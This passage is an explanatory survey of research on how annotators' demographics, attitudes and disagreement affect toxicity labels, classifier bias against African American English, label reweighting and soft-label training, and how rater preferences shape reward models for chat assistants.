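Suppose 40% of group A and 50% of group B would call a certain post offensive. A survey of 1,000 people from each group would almost certainly detect that gap, but knowing a person's group barely helps predict their answer. Without knowing an annotator's group, the best guess is "not offensive", which is right 55% of the time if the groups are the same size. Knowing the group doesn't improve that rate, because "not offensive" is still the best guess for a member of A, and either guess is right half the time for a member of B. Group membership accounts for about 1% of the variation in labels, and two people from the same group agree 51% of the time, compared with 50% for two from different groups.

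The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a group's average describes each of its members. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of white annotators, who may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, although this isn't true of every white annotator.

### Real groups and shuffled groups

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographics help a model to predict individual annotators' labels. They used data from 5,002 Americans, who made 111,780 judgements about whether social media comments were toxic. The basic model had a shared part that processed the comment and a separate output layer for each annotator, which learned that person's habits. A second version added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. In a third, they kept these extra layers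 but shuffled people between groups at random, to check whether any gain came only from the model's larger size.

Using the real groups did not significantly improve on the basic model or the shuffled groups. The F1 score was about 0.62 for women and about 0.68 for men in all three versions. But the basic model could already learn from about 17 labels per person, so the experiment suggests that demographics add little when a person's own labels are available. It doesn't show how useful demographics are without those labels, and it tested only one characteristic at a time.

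Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reached the opposite conclusion, partly from the same data. They gave their model a fuller profile of each annotator, including race, politics, education and age. The model scored 0.645 on toxicity, compared with 0.543 for one with a separate output layer for each annotator. On a hate speech dataset, the scores were 0.725 and 0.608. They argue that separate layers work badly when each person supplied only about 20 labels, which could have hidden the value of demographics in the earlier study.

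That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of demographics. The only other model without profiles was trained on majority labels, which put it at a disadvantage in predicting individuals' judgements. The published counts also imply that nearly all the annotators in the hate speech test, and about two-thirds of those in the toxicity test, had supplied training labels, so a detailed profile could have helped the model identify individual annotators.

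### A profile can work like a name

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment or safety, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 to predict each person's ratings. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary identity number, or both.

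When the model predicted how annotators whose earlier ratings it had seen would rate new texts, demographics helped a little and the annotator's ID helped much more. Adding demographics to the ID brought no substantial further gain. For annotators new to the model, neither made a noticeable difference. This is unsurprising for the ID, because the model had no earlier ratings to link it to. But demographics should have helped if the model had learned how, for example, older women tend to judge.

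Demographics improved predictions mainly for annotators with unusual profiles, and brought no consistent gain for those with common ones. This may be because a rare profile identifies an individual. In the offensiveness data, 17 annotators were white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree. The researchers also mention that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their judgements more strongly.

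The identity number also brought the model's predicted spread of ratings closer to the actual spread on contested texts. A model can therefore learn to represent disagreement from individuals' labels, without information about what caused the disagreement.

### Why the POPQUORN differences disappeared

Pei and Jurgens found that offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN differed by race and age. *Who and What?* reanalysed the same ratings and found no annotator characteristic with a reliable effect of its own. Out of 455 possible effects, seven were reliable. Five were features of the text, such as the number of hateful words and mentions of national, religious or political groups. The other two were interactions between the text and the annotator. Hateful words influenced older annotators more strongly, and responses to people's names, such as "Trump", differed by the annotator's gender.

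The two analyses are easier to reconcile than they look. *Who and What?* also reran the original statistical model, then added a personal baseline for each annotator to allow for some people being stricter than others. The estimated gaps hardly changed, but they became much less certain:

| Comparison | Gap, original model | Gap, with personal baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, compared with Asian | 0.18 (± 0.04) | 0.19 (± 0.16) |
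| Hispanic annotators, compared with Asian | −0.41 (± 0.08) | −0.40 (± 0.28) |
| Aged 60–64, compared with over 65 | 0.20 (± 0.05) | 0.19 (± 0.18) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would typically vary by chance. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant. None of the group differences were significant once the model included personal baselines.

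The standard errors became about 3.5 times as large when the analysis accounted for some annotators being stricter than others. For comparing groups, the 13,036 ratings from 262 people were therefore only as informative as about 1,000 independent ratings.

The reanalysis doesn't show that the groups judge alike, because the difference between Black and Asian annotators could plausibly be anything from −0.13 to 0.50 points. The main analysis also pulled small, uncertain effects towards zero, because searching through hundreds of possible effects would otherwise produce many false positives. Estimating the difference more precisely would require more annotators.

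Averaging ratings by one characteristic may hide differences that depend on another. In a separate hate speech dataset, *Who and What?* found that older people gave lower ratings than younger people among strong conservatives, but higher ratings among strong liberals.

But interactions can also arise by chance from which annotators labelled which posts. In the same dataset, Hindu annotators seemed to respond differently to posts full of slang and misspellings, apparently because they happened to receive ones they considered harmless. When the researchers split D3CODE's annotators into two random halves, only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both.

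### Small differences that show up in averages

Group differences can matter for averages even if they barely help predict an individual's label. In the opening example, one person's yes-or-no label has a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points, five times the gap between the groups. Averaging 100 people's labels cancels out most of this personal variation and reduces the standard deviation to about 5 points, half the gap, which makes the group difference easier to see.

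*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in AI models' predictions for DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN. Some models received only the text, some also received the annotator's demographic profile, and some had to reason about how that profile might affect the annotator's judgement.

Profiles made almost no difference to how well the models predicted an individual's judgement. Before further training, the models' balanced accuracy was 58.7% without profiles and 58.8% when they reasoned about profiles, where guessing would score 50%. After training, the scores were 58.3% and 56.5% respectively. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for everyone who had judged a text, profiles helped the models estimate what share would call it offensive. The typical error fell from roughly 44 percentage points to 36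 before training, and from 35 to 27 after it.

Some of that improvement may have little to do with knowledge of particular groups. A model without profiles gets the same input for every annotator of a text, so its yes-or-no predictions will tend to be all "yes" or all "no". Varying the profile varies the answers, which could bring their average closer to that of a divided public even if the model assigns the differences to the wrong people. The models without profiles also overestimated agreement. They predicted that 37% of the texts would offend fewer than 10% of people, but the actual share was only 17%. Reasoning about profiles reduced the predicted share to 26%.

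Group membership is also a weak predictor of an individual's judgement in the human labels. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. Depending on the dataset, pairs of annotators agreed 63% to 71% of the time, and sharing a demographic group changed that by at most 3.1 percentage points.

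Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, looked for conditions in which demographics improve predictions of individual annotators' judgements. They split a hate speech dataset into training and test data in 1,400 ways, with different annotators in each part. Demographics tended to help when annotators mostly agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. They also helped more when there was more training data and when the test annotators' combinations of characteristics had appeared in training.

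In one favourable case, adding demographics raised a model's AUC from 64.7 to 66.0. AUC measures how well the model ranks hateful comments above harmless ones, and guessing scores 50. Shuffled demographics gave 64.5, so the gain came from the real demographics. In an unfavourable case, the model scored 90.4 with or without them. Cai and Zafarani therefore recommend predicting from the text first and letting demographics adjust the prediction mainly when the model is unsure.

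### Disagreement inside communities

Broad categories such as race and gender might predict judgements poorly because most posts have nothing to do with them. The study of reclaimed slurs by Chance and colleagues is a more demanding test, because each annotator belonged to a community that had reclaimed the slur they were judging. The annotators labelled 100 posts for each of three slurs. Among other things, they said whether the slur was derogatory and whether they would want a moderation system to report the post, first supposing that its author belonged to the community and then supposing that the author did not.

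Agreement was highest on whether the slur was derogatory, but Krippendorff's alpha was still only 0.19 to 0.33. Black annotators' agreement on whether to report a post containing the n-word was 0.17 when the post's author was Black and −0.06, slightly worse than chance, when the author was not. In interviews, annotators described how their upbringing and experiences had shaped their views of these words.

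Some disagreement came from missing context. One reader took a tweet's joke about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Someone who misses a reference doesn't necessarily view the slur differently.

The 21 annotators received no training in the task, and the study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show whether members of a community agree more with one another than with outsiders. It does show that hiring one Black annotator or one gay annotator isn't enough to learn what "the community" thinks of a post.

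### Attitudes, values and past labels

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much of the variation in labels annotators' recorded characteristics could explain. They also separated out the part explained by differences between the texts. The table shows five of their datasets, with voting in the 2012 US presidential election for comparison:

| Judgement | Recorded characteristics | Explained by characteristics | Explained by text | Unexplained |
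|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Irony | Demographics | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Toxicity (Sap and colleagues) | Demographics and attitudes | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Toxicity (the data Orlikowski and colleagues used in 2023) | Demographics, attitudes and behaviour | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
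| Presidential vote | Demographics, attitudes and behaviour | 71.9% | – | 28.1% |

The highest figure for labels comes from the dataset with the most information about its annotators, which suggests that attitudes and behaviour explain some variation that demographics don't. But the datasets also differ in their tasks and annotators, and demographics alone explained 9.1% of the variation in judgements of irony. The unexplained variation includes careless mistakes as well as lasting, unmeasured differences between annotators.

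The 4.5% for the data from Sap and colleagues is for single ratings of a mixture of posts. In their other study, they averaged each person's ratings of five anti-Black posts closely related to the beliefs they measured, and racist beliefs alone accounted for about a third of the variation in how racist participants found the posts. An attitude can therefore predict a person's general tendency on a related subject fairly well but predict their next label poorly.

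*Who and What?* analysed the two halves of D3CODE's annotators separately, and the moral value of care was the only annotator characteristic with a reliable effect of its own in both. In a third dataset, the only characteristics with such an effect in all three samples were whether annotators were fine with seeing a particular comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Both questions are nearly the same as asking whether the comment is toxic, so the answers predict toxicity judgements well but don't explain much about them.

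*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of information for predicting an annotator's ratings: demographics, examples of the annotator's earlier ratings, and a short description of the annotator's values that a language model had inferred from those ratings. Earlier ratings improved predictions most on four large datasets. The descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings. Demographics usually added little, except in a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was a strong predictor.

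The language model inferred annotators' values from the same kind of ratings that it then helped to predict, so a description such as "concerned about harm" may partly reflect a tendency to give high ratings. The result therefore doesn't prove that values matter more than demographics.

Experience is harder to assess because few datasets record it. *Who and What?* found that having been the target of toxic comments affected ratings only in combination with views about technology's effect on society. A yes-or-no question about such comments also can't distinguish one rude reply from years of abuse.

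### Recruiting for averages and for range

A quota, which reserves places in the annotator pool for particular groups, can correct an average rating that is skewed because the mix of groups is wrong. Recruiting more people from a targeted group can make the labels stricter or more lenient. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared annotators who belonged to the group a post was about with annotators who didn't. Outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but they rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did.

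Quotas are much worse at capturing the range of views inside a group. Suppose 30% of group B find a post offensive for a reason that outsiders would miss. If one member of B labels the post, the dataset has a 70% chance of missing this view. With five members the chance falls to 17%, and with ten to 3%. The project therefore needs several members of the group to label each post, even if the annotator pool includes many of them.

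Several members of a group may still not cover its range of views if they are too alike in other ways. Ten women recruited through a network of AI researchers would satisfy a gender quota but might share an education, a profession and many opinions. A project that wants a range of views on sexism could ask recruits about their attitudes to gender roles, or have them label the same small set of posts, and then choose people whose answers differ.

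## How a skewed annotator pool makes a classifier biased

Even a pool of annotators with a wide range of views can produce a one-sided classifier, because the classifier learns only from the final training labels, and some views may be missing from those. The project may recruit few people who hold a view, those people may label only a small part of the dataset, or other annotators may outvote them.

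An unbalanced annotator pool sometimes shifts the labels only slightly. In *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Liu and colleagues found that men labeled 12.1% of Wikipedia comments toxic, while women labeled 16.4% of the same comments toxic. About two-thirds of this dataset's annotators were men, according to Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, so giving men and women equal weight would raise the overall rate only from about 13.5% to 14.2%. The language gap was a little wider, with native English speakers labeling 16.9% of comments toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%.

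Small average gaps can hide large ones on particular kinds of post, and merging the votes can then remove one side completely.

### Outvoted on every post

Suppose ten people label every post in a dataset, and three of them belong to a religious minority. Jokes about the minority's clothing offend all three and none of the other seven. Each joke gets the majority label "not offensive" by seven votes to three. The training data look the same as if nobody had objected, and the classifier learns to label all such jokes "not offensive".

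An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the problem. If the test labels come from the same kind of vote, the classifier will score 100% on the jokes.

Most projects show each post to only a few members of a larger pool. Suppose a minority making up 30% of the pool finds certain jokes offensive, and five people chosen at random vote on each one. About 16% of the jokes will get the label "offensive", but a classifier that picks the likelier label will still classify all the jokes as inoffensive. Collecting more votes per joke makes the "offensive" label rarer, from 30% of the jokes with one vote each to 10% with nine.

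Majority voting can hide a group's view even if the annotator pool has the same makeup as the population. If a group makes up 30% of both users and annotators, the majority label matches what most users think but hides the objections of nearly a third. If the group makes up 60% of users but only 30% of annotators, the label also fails to match what most users think. Recruiting annotators in proportion to users would fix that mismatch, but majority voting would still hide the views of groups that are a minority of users.

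### A few people who do most of the work

A pool can look large and varied on paper while a handful of people produce most of the data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied this in three datasets for testing language understanding, whose examples crowdworkers had written:

| Dataset | Writers | Share written by the top five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 84 | 53% |
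| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 132 | 70% |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 380 | 22% |

One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. Adding the writer's identity to BERT's input for each question raised its accuracy on that dataset from 52.2% to 56.4%, so the writer's identity carried information about the answers. BERT could also identify the most productive writers from their questions alone, especially in CommonsenseQA.

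Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on questions written by annotators who had written none of the training data. On OpenBookQA, it scored 12 to 23 percentage points lower on these questions than on a random selection. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

To check whether the new writers' questions were simply harder, the researchers took one prolific writer at a time and moved some of that person's questions from the test set to the training set. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that BERT had needed to learn the person's habits. Accuracy on MNLI barely changed, perhaps because that dataset was much larger and relied less on a few writers.

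These figures don't show how large the effect would be for labels today, because writing a question leaves far more room for personal style than choosing "offensive" or "not offensive", and BERT is now an old model. But a project can run the same test on labels by keeping all the labels from some annotators out of training and checking whether the model predicts their judgements as well as it predicts everyone else's.

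### African American English

The best-known evidence that biased labels lead to biased classifiers concerns African American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined the 25,000 tweets that Davidson and colleagues had sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither, and another dataset of about 100,000 tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. Tweets that looked more like African American English were more likely to be labeled "offensive" in the smaller dataset (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

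These correlations don't prove that the annotators misjudged the tweets. Davidson and colleagues had found their tweets by searching for terms from a database of hate speech, which probably brought in many friendly uses of reclaimed slurs. Annotators might also find some of the words most typical of the dialect in these datasets, such as "ass", offensive from anyone. How the researchers chose the tweets may therefore have contributed to the correlations, along with how annotators judged them.

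A classifier can learn the link whatever its cause. Sap and colleagues trained one on each dataset and measured its errors on tweets not used in training. "White-aligned" tweets use wording more typical of white Americans. Each figure is a share of the tweets that annotators had given some other label.

| Classifier's mistake | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller dataset: wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
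| Smaller dataset: wrongly called harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Larger dataset: wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger dataset: wrongly called harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers were too lenient on one dialect and too harsh on the other, African American English. They flagged many tweets in that dialect that the annotators had not.

The researchers then ran the classifiers on other collections of tweets. Tweets in African American English were more than twice as likely as white-aligned tweets to be labeled "offensive" or "abusive". In a collection of tweets by users who had reported their race, Black users' tweets were 1.5 times as likely as white users' to be labeled "offensive". These comparisons assume that the two groups' tweets were equally offensive on average, which the researchers did not check.

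Perspective, a commercial toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, behaved similarly on simple sentences. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although the two mean the same thing in African American English and neither is an insult.

Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators would judge the tweets differently if they knew more about them. Workers on Mechanical Turk labelled 1,351 tweets under one of three conditions. Some saw only the text, some also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and some received a prompt to think about the author's likely race. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for tweets in African American English:

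| Question | Text only | Told the dialect | Prompted about race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. Some of the original labels therefore probably reflected missing context rather than a settled opinion about the tweet. But some workers may have answered "no" to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures are not necessarily more accurate. The researchers did not train a classifier on the new labels to see whether it would be less biased.

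About 75% of the workers were white, but the pool's racial mix may not explain the bias. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found African American English. Giving annotators information about dialect might therefore help more than changing the racial mix.

### Later checks of moderation systems

Other researchers found the same pattern in a 2019 study that trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, which Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) describe in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. All five classifiers labelled tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in standard American English.

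Sabadin and colleagues also describe a 2021 test in which four hate speech detectors correctly labelled only 18% to 40% of harmless posts containing reclaimed slurs. They handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Classifiers can evidently learn that a rude word is sometimes harmless, probably if their training data contain enough correctly labelled harmless uses.

In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier trained on labelled comments. Its average toxicity score was 0.28 for 10,000 tweets in African American English and 0.15 for 10,000 in standard American English. Nobody had checked whether the tweets were harmless, so some of that gap could reflect real differences in the tweets' content.

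*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that their performance varied widely. In one dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only half were toxic, so at least 185 flags were false alarms. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts in the whole dataset, but it missed 75% of the toxic ones. Hartmann and colleagues could not see the services' training data, so they could not tell how much of the problem came from annotators.

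Moderation systems built on large language models often have trouble with reclaimed slurs too. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight such systems on the 300 posts that members of the relevant communities had labelled for the earlier study by Chance and colleagues. The systems' agreement with the community's majority labels was low (overall kappa between −0.10 and 0.30). Agreement was lowest for the n-word, on which nearly every system did worse than chance. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs, though its developers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots.

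Explaining reclaimed slurs in the instructions helped some systems and made others worse. The F1 score of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the model became more lenient towards both derogatory and reclaimed posts, so it did not get better at telling them apart.

The community annotators disagreed a good deal with each other, which makes high agreement with their majority label hard to achieve. The systems that Chance and Chang tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also far from the strongest available in late 2026. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, Davidson (2025) found that larger models' judgements came close to those of 1,854 people when simulated posts included information about the author. Biases remained, particularly in smaller models.

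Brown and colleagues' results seem to conflict with these audits. They compared labels from three language models with those of individual annotators in four datasets. The models were at most about 5% more likely to agree with one demographic group than with another, and the favoured group varied by dataset. For example, the models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness in POPQUORN, but more with non-white annotators about toxicity in another dataset.

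Matching one group's judgements more closely is a different kind of bias from penalising one group's speech. If Black and white annotators both judged a post in African American English acceptable, a model that flagged it would disagree with both groups equally. Brown and colleagues would find no demographic gap, although the person who wrote the post would still be penalised.

A language model's bias against a dialect may come from its training text as well as from annotators. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that filters remove much African American English from the text used to train language models, and puts the dialect's share of documents in major datasets as low as 0.007%. A model trained on so little of the dialect might misread it even if every later label were fair.

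### Copying labels from the under-represented group

A project that knows its pool is lopsided can adjust the labels it already has. Survey researchers do this routinely. If women are half of the population but a third of the people who answered, each woman's answer counts for more. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied the same idea to training data. Each annotator's labels get a weight:

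weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

The project then copies labels from the under-represented group until the proportions are right.

Eckman and colleagues tested the method on simulated annotators. They started with 3,000 tweets, each with 12 real labels, and treated the share of "offensive" labels as the population's true opinion. They simulated a population that was half lenient and half strict. Depending on the simulation, lenient people were 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than average to call a tweet offensive, and strict people were more likely by the same amount.

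Suppose half of the population would call a tweet offensive. With a 30-point shift, each lenient person has a 20% chance of calling it offensive and each strict person an 80% chance. The researchers' four versions of the training data would then give these results on average:

| Training data | Lenient labels per tweet | Strict labels per tweet | Share labelled "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 50% |
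| Too few strict labels | 6 | 3 | 40% |
| Too few strict, extra lenient | 9 | 3 | 35% |
| Strict labels copied | 6 | 3, each used twice | 50% |

In the pool with six lenient labels and three strict ones, lenient annotators get a weight of 0.5 / 0.667, or 0.75, and strict ones get 0.5 / 0.333, or 1.5. Each strict label should therefore count twice as much as a lenient one, so the method adds one copy of it.

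The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on each version. They measured calibration, or how closely the model's predicted probability matched the share of real annotators who had called a tweet offensive. Models trained on the unbalanced data were worse calibrated, especially when the two types of annotator differed more. Copying the strict labels restored calibration to about the level of models trained on the balanced data.

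The F1 scores hardly differed between the four versions. F1 depends only on whether a prediction falls above or below a cut-off, so it doesn't change if the model's estimate for a tweet falls from 80% to 70%. A team that checks only F1 could therefore miss the effect of a skewed pool. That effect would matter to a platform that sends posts to human moderators according to the predicted probability.

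Copying did not clearly help with hate speech, which accounted for only 16.7% of the labels. When the two types of annotator differed moderately, the models trained on unbalanced data were slightly better calibrated than the one trained on balanced data. Eckman and colleagues think there may have been too few hate speech labels for copying to make a difference. On tweets that divided the annotators almost evenly, copying showed signs of helping with hate speech as well.

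The simulation also suits the method unusually well, because annotators differed only by type and the researchers knew everyone's type. Researchers on a real project would have to guess which characteristics matter, ask annotators about them and find reliable figures for the population. If they weighted by gender when the disagreement came from attitudes to sexism, the labels might barely change.

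Copying a label also adds no new information. The adjusted data have 12 labels per tweet, but by a standard survey formula those 12 are only as informative as about eight independent labels.

### Training on the disagreement

Weighting doesn't save a minority's view if a majority vote then discards it. Eckman and colleagues avoided this by keeping every label as a separate training example. Soft labels have much the same effect. If q is the share of annotators who called a post offensive and p is the probability the model predicts, training tries to minimise this loss, or penalty:

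loss = −q × log(p) − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

For the jokes about religious clothing, q is 0.3. The loss is 0.61 if the model predicts 30% and 1.39 if it predicts 1%, so training moves the model towards 30%. With a majority label, q would be 0 and the loss would keep falling as p approached 0, so training would move the model towards predicting a 0% chance that the jokes were harmful.

Training on soft labels takes little extra effort, but the project has to collect and keep several labels per post to know how people divide on each one. It also still has to decide what to do when they disagree. A platform that removes posts only when the prediction exceeds 50% would still leave up all the jokes. And a prediction of 30% doesn't show whether the same people object every time or different people object to different jokes.

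A model can preserve that information by having a separate output layer for each annotator, like the basic model that Orlikowski and colleagues tested. The loss is a sum over every label that somebody actually gave:

loss = sum of error(label from annotator j on post i, model's prediction for annotator j on post i)

The error is usually the same kind of penalty as for soft labels, with q equal to 1 or 0. After training, three outputs in the example would flag the jokes and seven would pass them. The platform could then take a vote, average the outputs or check whether any particular annotators objected.

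This method needs many labels from each person. The standard small version of BERT summarises a post as 768 numbers, so each annotator's yes-or-no output has 769 values to learn. Annotators in POPQUORN and EXIST typically gave fewer than 60 labels each. Separate outputs did badly in Zhang and Çöltekin's comparison, and they blamed a similar shortage. The method is better suited to a dataset like MuDAS, in which the same three people labelled thousands of comments in each dialect. The method also has no output for anyone outside the pool.

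Other models represent each annotator by a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and use one output layer for everybody. People who judge alike get similar embeddings, so the model can use one person's labels to help predict another's. Xu and Jurgens report that this approach can handle thousands of annotators with few labels each, and that models that share information between annotators have generally done best. Liu and colleagues use demographic groups for a similar purpose. Their method starts with the labels typical of an annotator's groups and adjusts as that person supplies more labels.

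Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets the user choose whose votes count. The model receives the post, an embedding for the annotator and information about the annotator's demographic groups, and it learns to predict that person's label:

loss = sum of error(label from annotator j on post i, prediction from post i, annotator j and j's groups)

The user then specifies the make-up of a jury, and the model predicts how each juror would vote and combines the votes. If four of twelve jurors belonged to the religious minority, the jokes would stay up by eight votes to four. If seven did, the jokes would come down. Recruitment and majority voting also determine whose views prevail, but nobody has to state that choice, whereas jury learning requires somebody to choose the jury openly and defend the choice.

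The jurors' votes are still predictions. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics did not noticeably improve predictions of how annotators new to a model would judge, so a jury is more trustworthy when its members are real annotators with many past labels. Xu and Jurgens warn that such models may reproduce stereotypes about a subgroup when there is little data on it.

Large language models can also be used to predict how people will disagree, but having them reason first has produced mixed results. Xu and Jurgens cite one 2026 study in which step-by-step reasoning improved the predictions, and another in which long reasoning mainly helped models reach a final answer and did less to improve their estimates of how opinions divide.

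To test any of these methods, the project has to keep individual labels in its test set as well, which adds to the cost and the privacy risk. If the test set contains only majority labels, a model that correctly predicts the three objections to the jokes will get no credit for it.

### Groups that are missing or barely present

Weighting cannot restore the views of a group with no annotators in the pool, because there are no labels to weight. A project could combine the missing group with another, but that assumes the two groups judge alike. If the uncertain estimates from POPQUORN are right, Black and Hispanic annotators differ from white annotators in opposite directions, so using one group to stand in for the other would move the labels the wrong way.

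A group with very few annotators can be almost as difficult. Suppose a group makes up 30% of the population but supplies only three of the 100 people in a pool, so each of the three gets a weight of 10. If half of the group's members would find a post offensive, there is a one-in-four chance that all three annotators will give the same answer. The weighted data would then show the group as unanimous when it is evenly split. If one of the three is careless, that person's mistakes will also count ten times. Survey researchers often cap very large weights for this reason, accepting some skew in return for more stable results.

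The three may also all be unusual in the same way. For example, people who sign up for online labelling work in English may be younger, better educated or more used to rude posts than the rest of their group. Weighting by group membership gives their labels more influence but doesn't correct for these differences. Weighting by age and education as well would help only if the pool contained some older and less educated members of the group.

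Recruiting more members of a group reduces chance error, but the volunteers still may not be typical of the group if the project keeps finding them in the same place. With three randomly chosen members, the estimated share of the group that objects to such a post would typically be off by about 29 percentage points. With thirty, it would be off by about 9. Copying the first three people's labels ten times would also produce thirty labels per post, but the typical error would still be about 29 points.

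## How raters shape chat assistants

A chat assistant starts as a language model that continues text, and developers then train it to give answers that people like. Raters choose between answers, and a reward model learns from these choices, called preference data, to score any answer. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. Raters see only a tiny share of the answers the assistant will give, so the reward model applies the preferences of a few people to all the others.

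### From comparisons to habits

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use as their starting point:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

The chance that a rater prefers one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. With a gap of 1, the higher-scored response has a 73% chance of being preferred, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

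Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) gives an answer's score under DPO as β × log(its probability now / its probability before training), where β is a constant that developers often set to 0.1.

A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the assistant when the constant β is this small. Suppose raters choose the version of an answer that contains a certain phrase 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that rate to a score gap of 0.2. With β at 0.1, training has to multiply the odds of using the phrase by e², or about 7.4, to match this gap. An assistant that used the phrase half the time would end up using it 88% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this limit, but an assistant can still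 show a preference much more strongly than its raters did.

### When raters want opposite things

If half of the raters always prefer blunt answers and the other half always prefer gentle ones, each style wins half of the comparisons between them, so the reward model gives both the same score. It would also score them equally if no rater had a preference.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They imagine a company whose assistant advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to favour answers that leave the grants out, which slightly improves the service for most students but badly harms those who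 need the money. A comparison records which answer a rater preferred, but not how much the difference mattered to them. They proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone.

They also proved that a pooled reward model ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. The resulting ranking can differ from majority rule. Suppose the assistant can write about scholarships only, grants only or both. Among the raters, 60% like the scholarships answer best, then both, then grants. The other 40% like both best, then grants, then scholarships.

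| Answer | Against scholarships | Against both | Against grants | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarships only | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Grants only | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The answer about both gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the answer about scholarships only. The scores from fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these figures imply that 58% of raters prefer "both" to "scholarships only", when only 40% do. Without the grants answer, the scholarships answer would have won by 60% to 40%. The winner therefore depends on which answers the raters see as well as on who the raters are.

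Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% pretended to like "both" least, its Borda count would fall to 40% and their favourite would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a real case of hidden context in HH, a set of comparisons published by Anthropic. Some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but a reward model trained on all the comparisons has no information about which instruction applied. The researchers tested reward models on replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful reply higher 52% of the time, one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so 4% of the time, and one trained on both did so 25% of the time.

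They then trained a reward model to give each answer a range of scores, and ranked answers by the low end of the range. This ranking placed the harmful reply higher only 13% of the time and was just two percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness. The conflict here was between two sets of instructions, but the method doesn't require information about the source of a disagreement, so it could also flag answers that divide groups of raters.

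### Four rater pools

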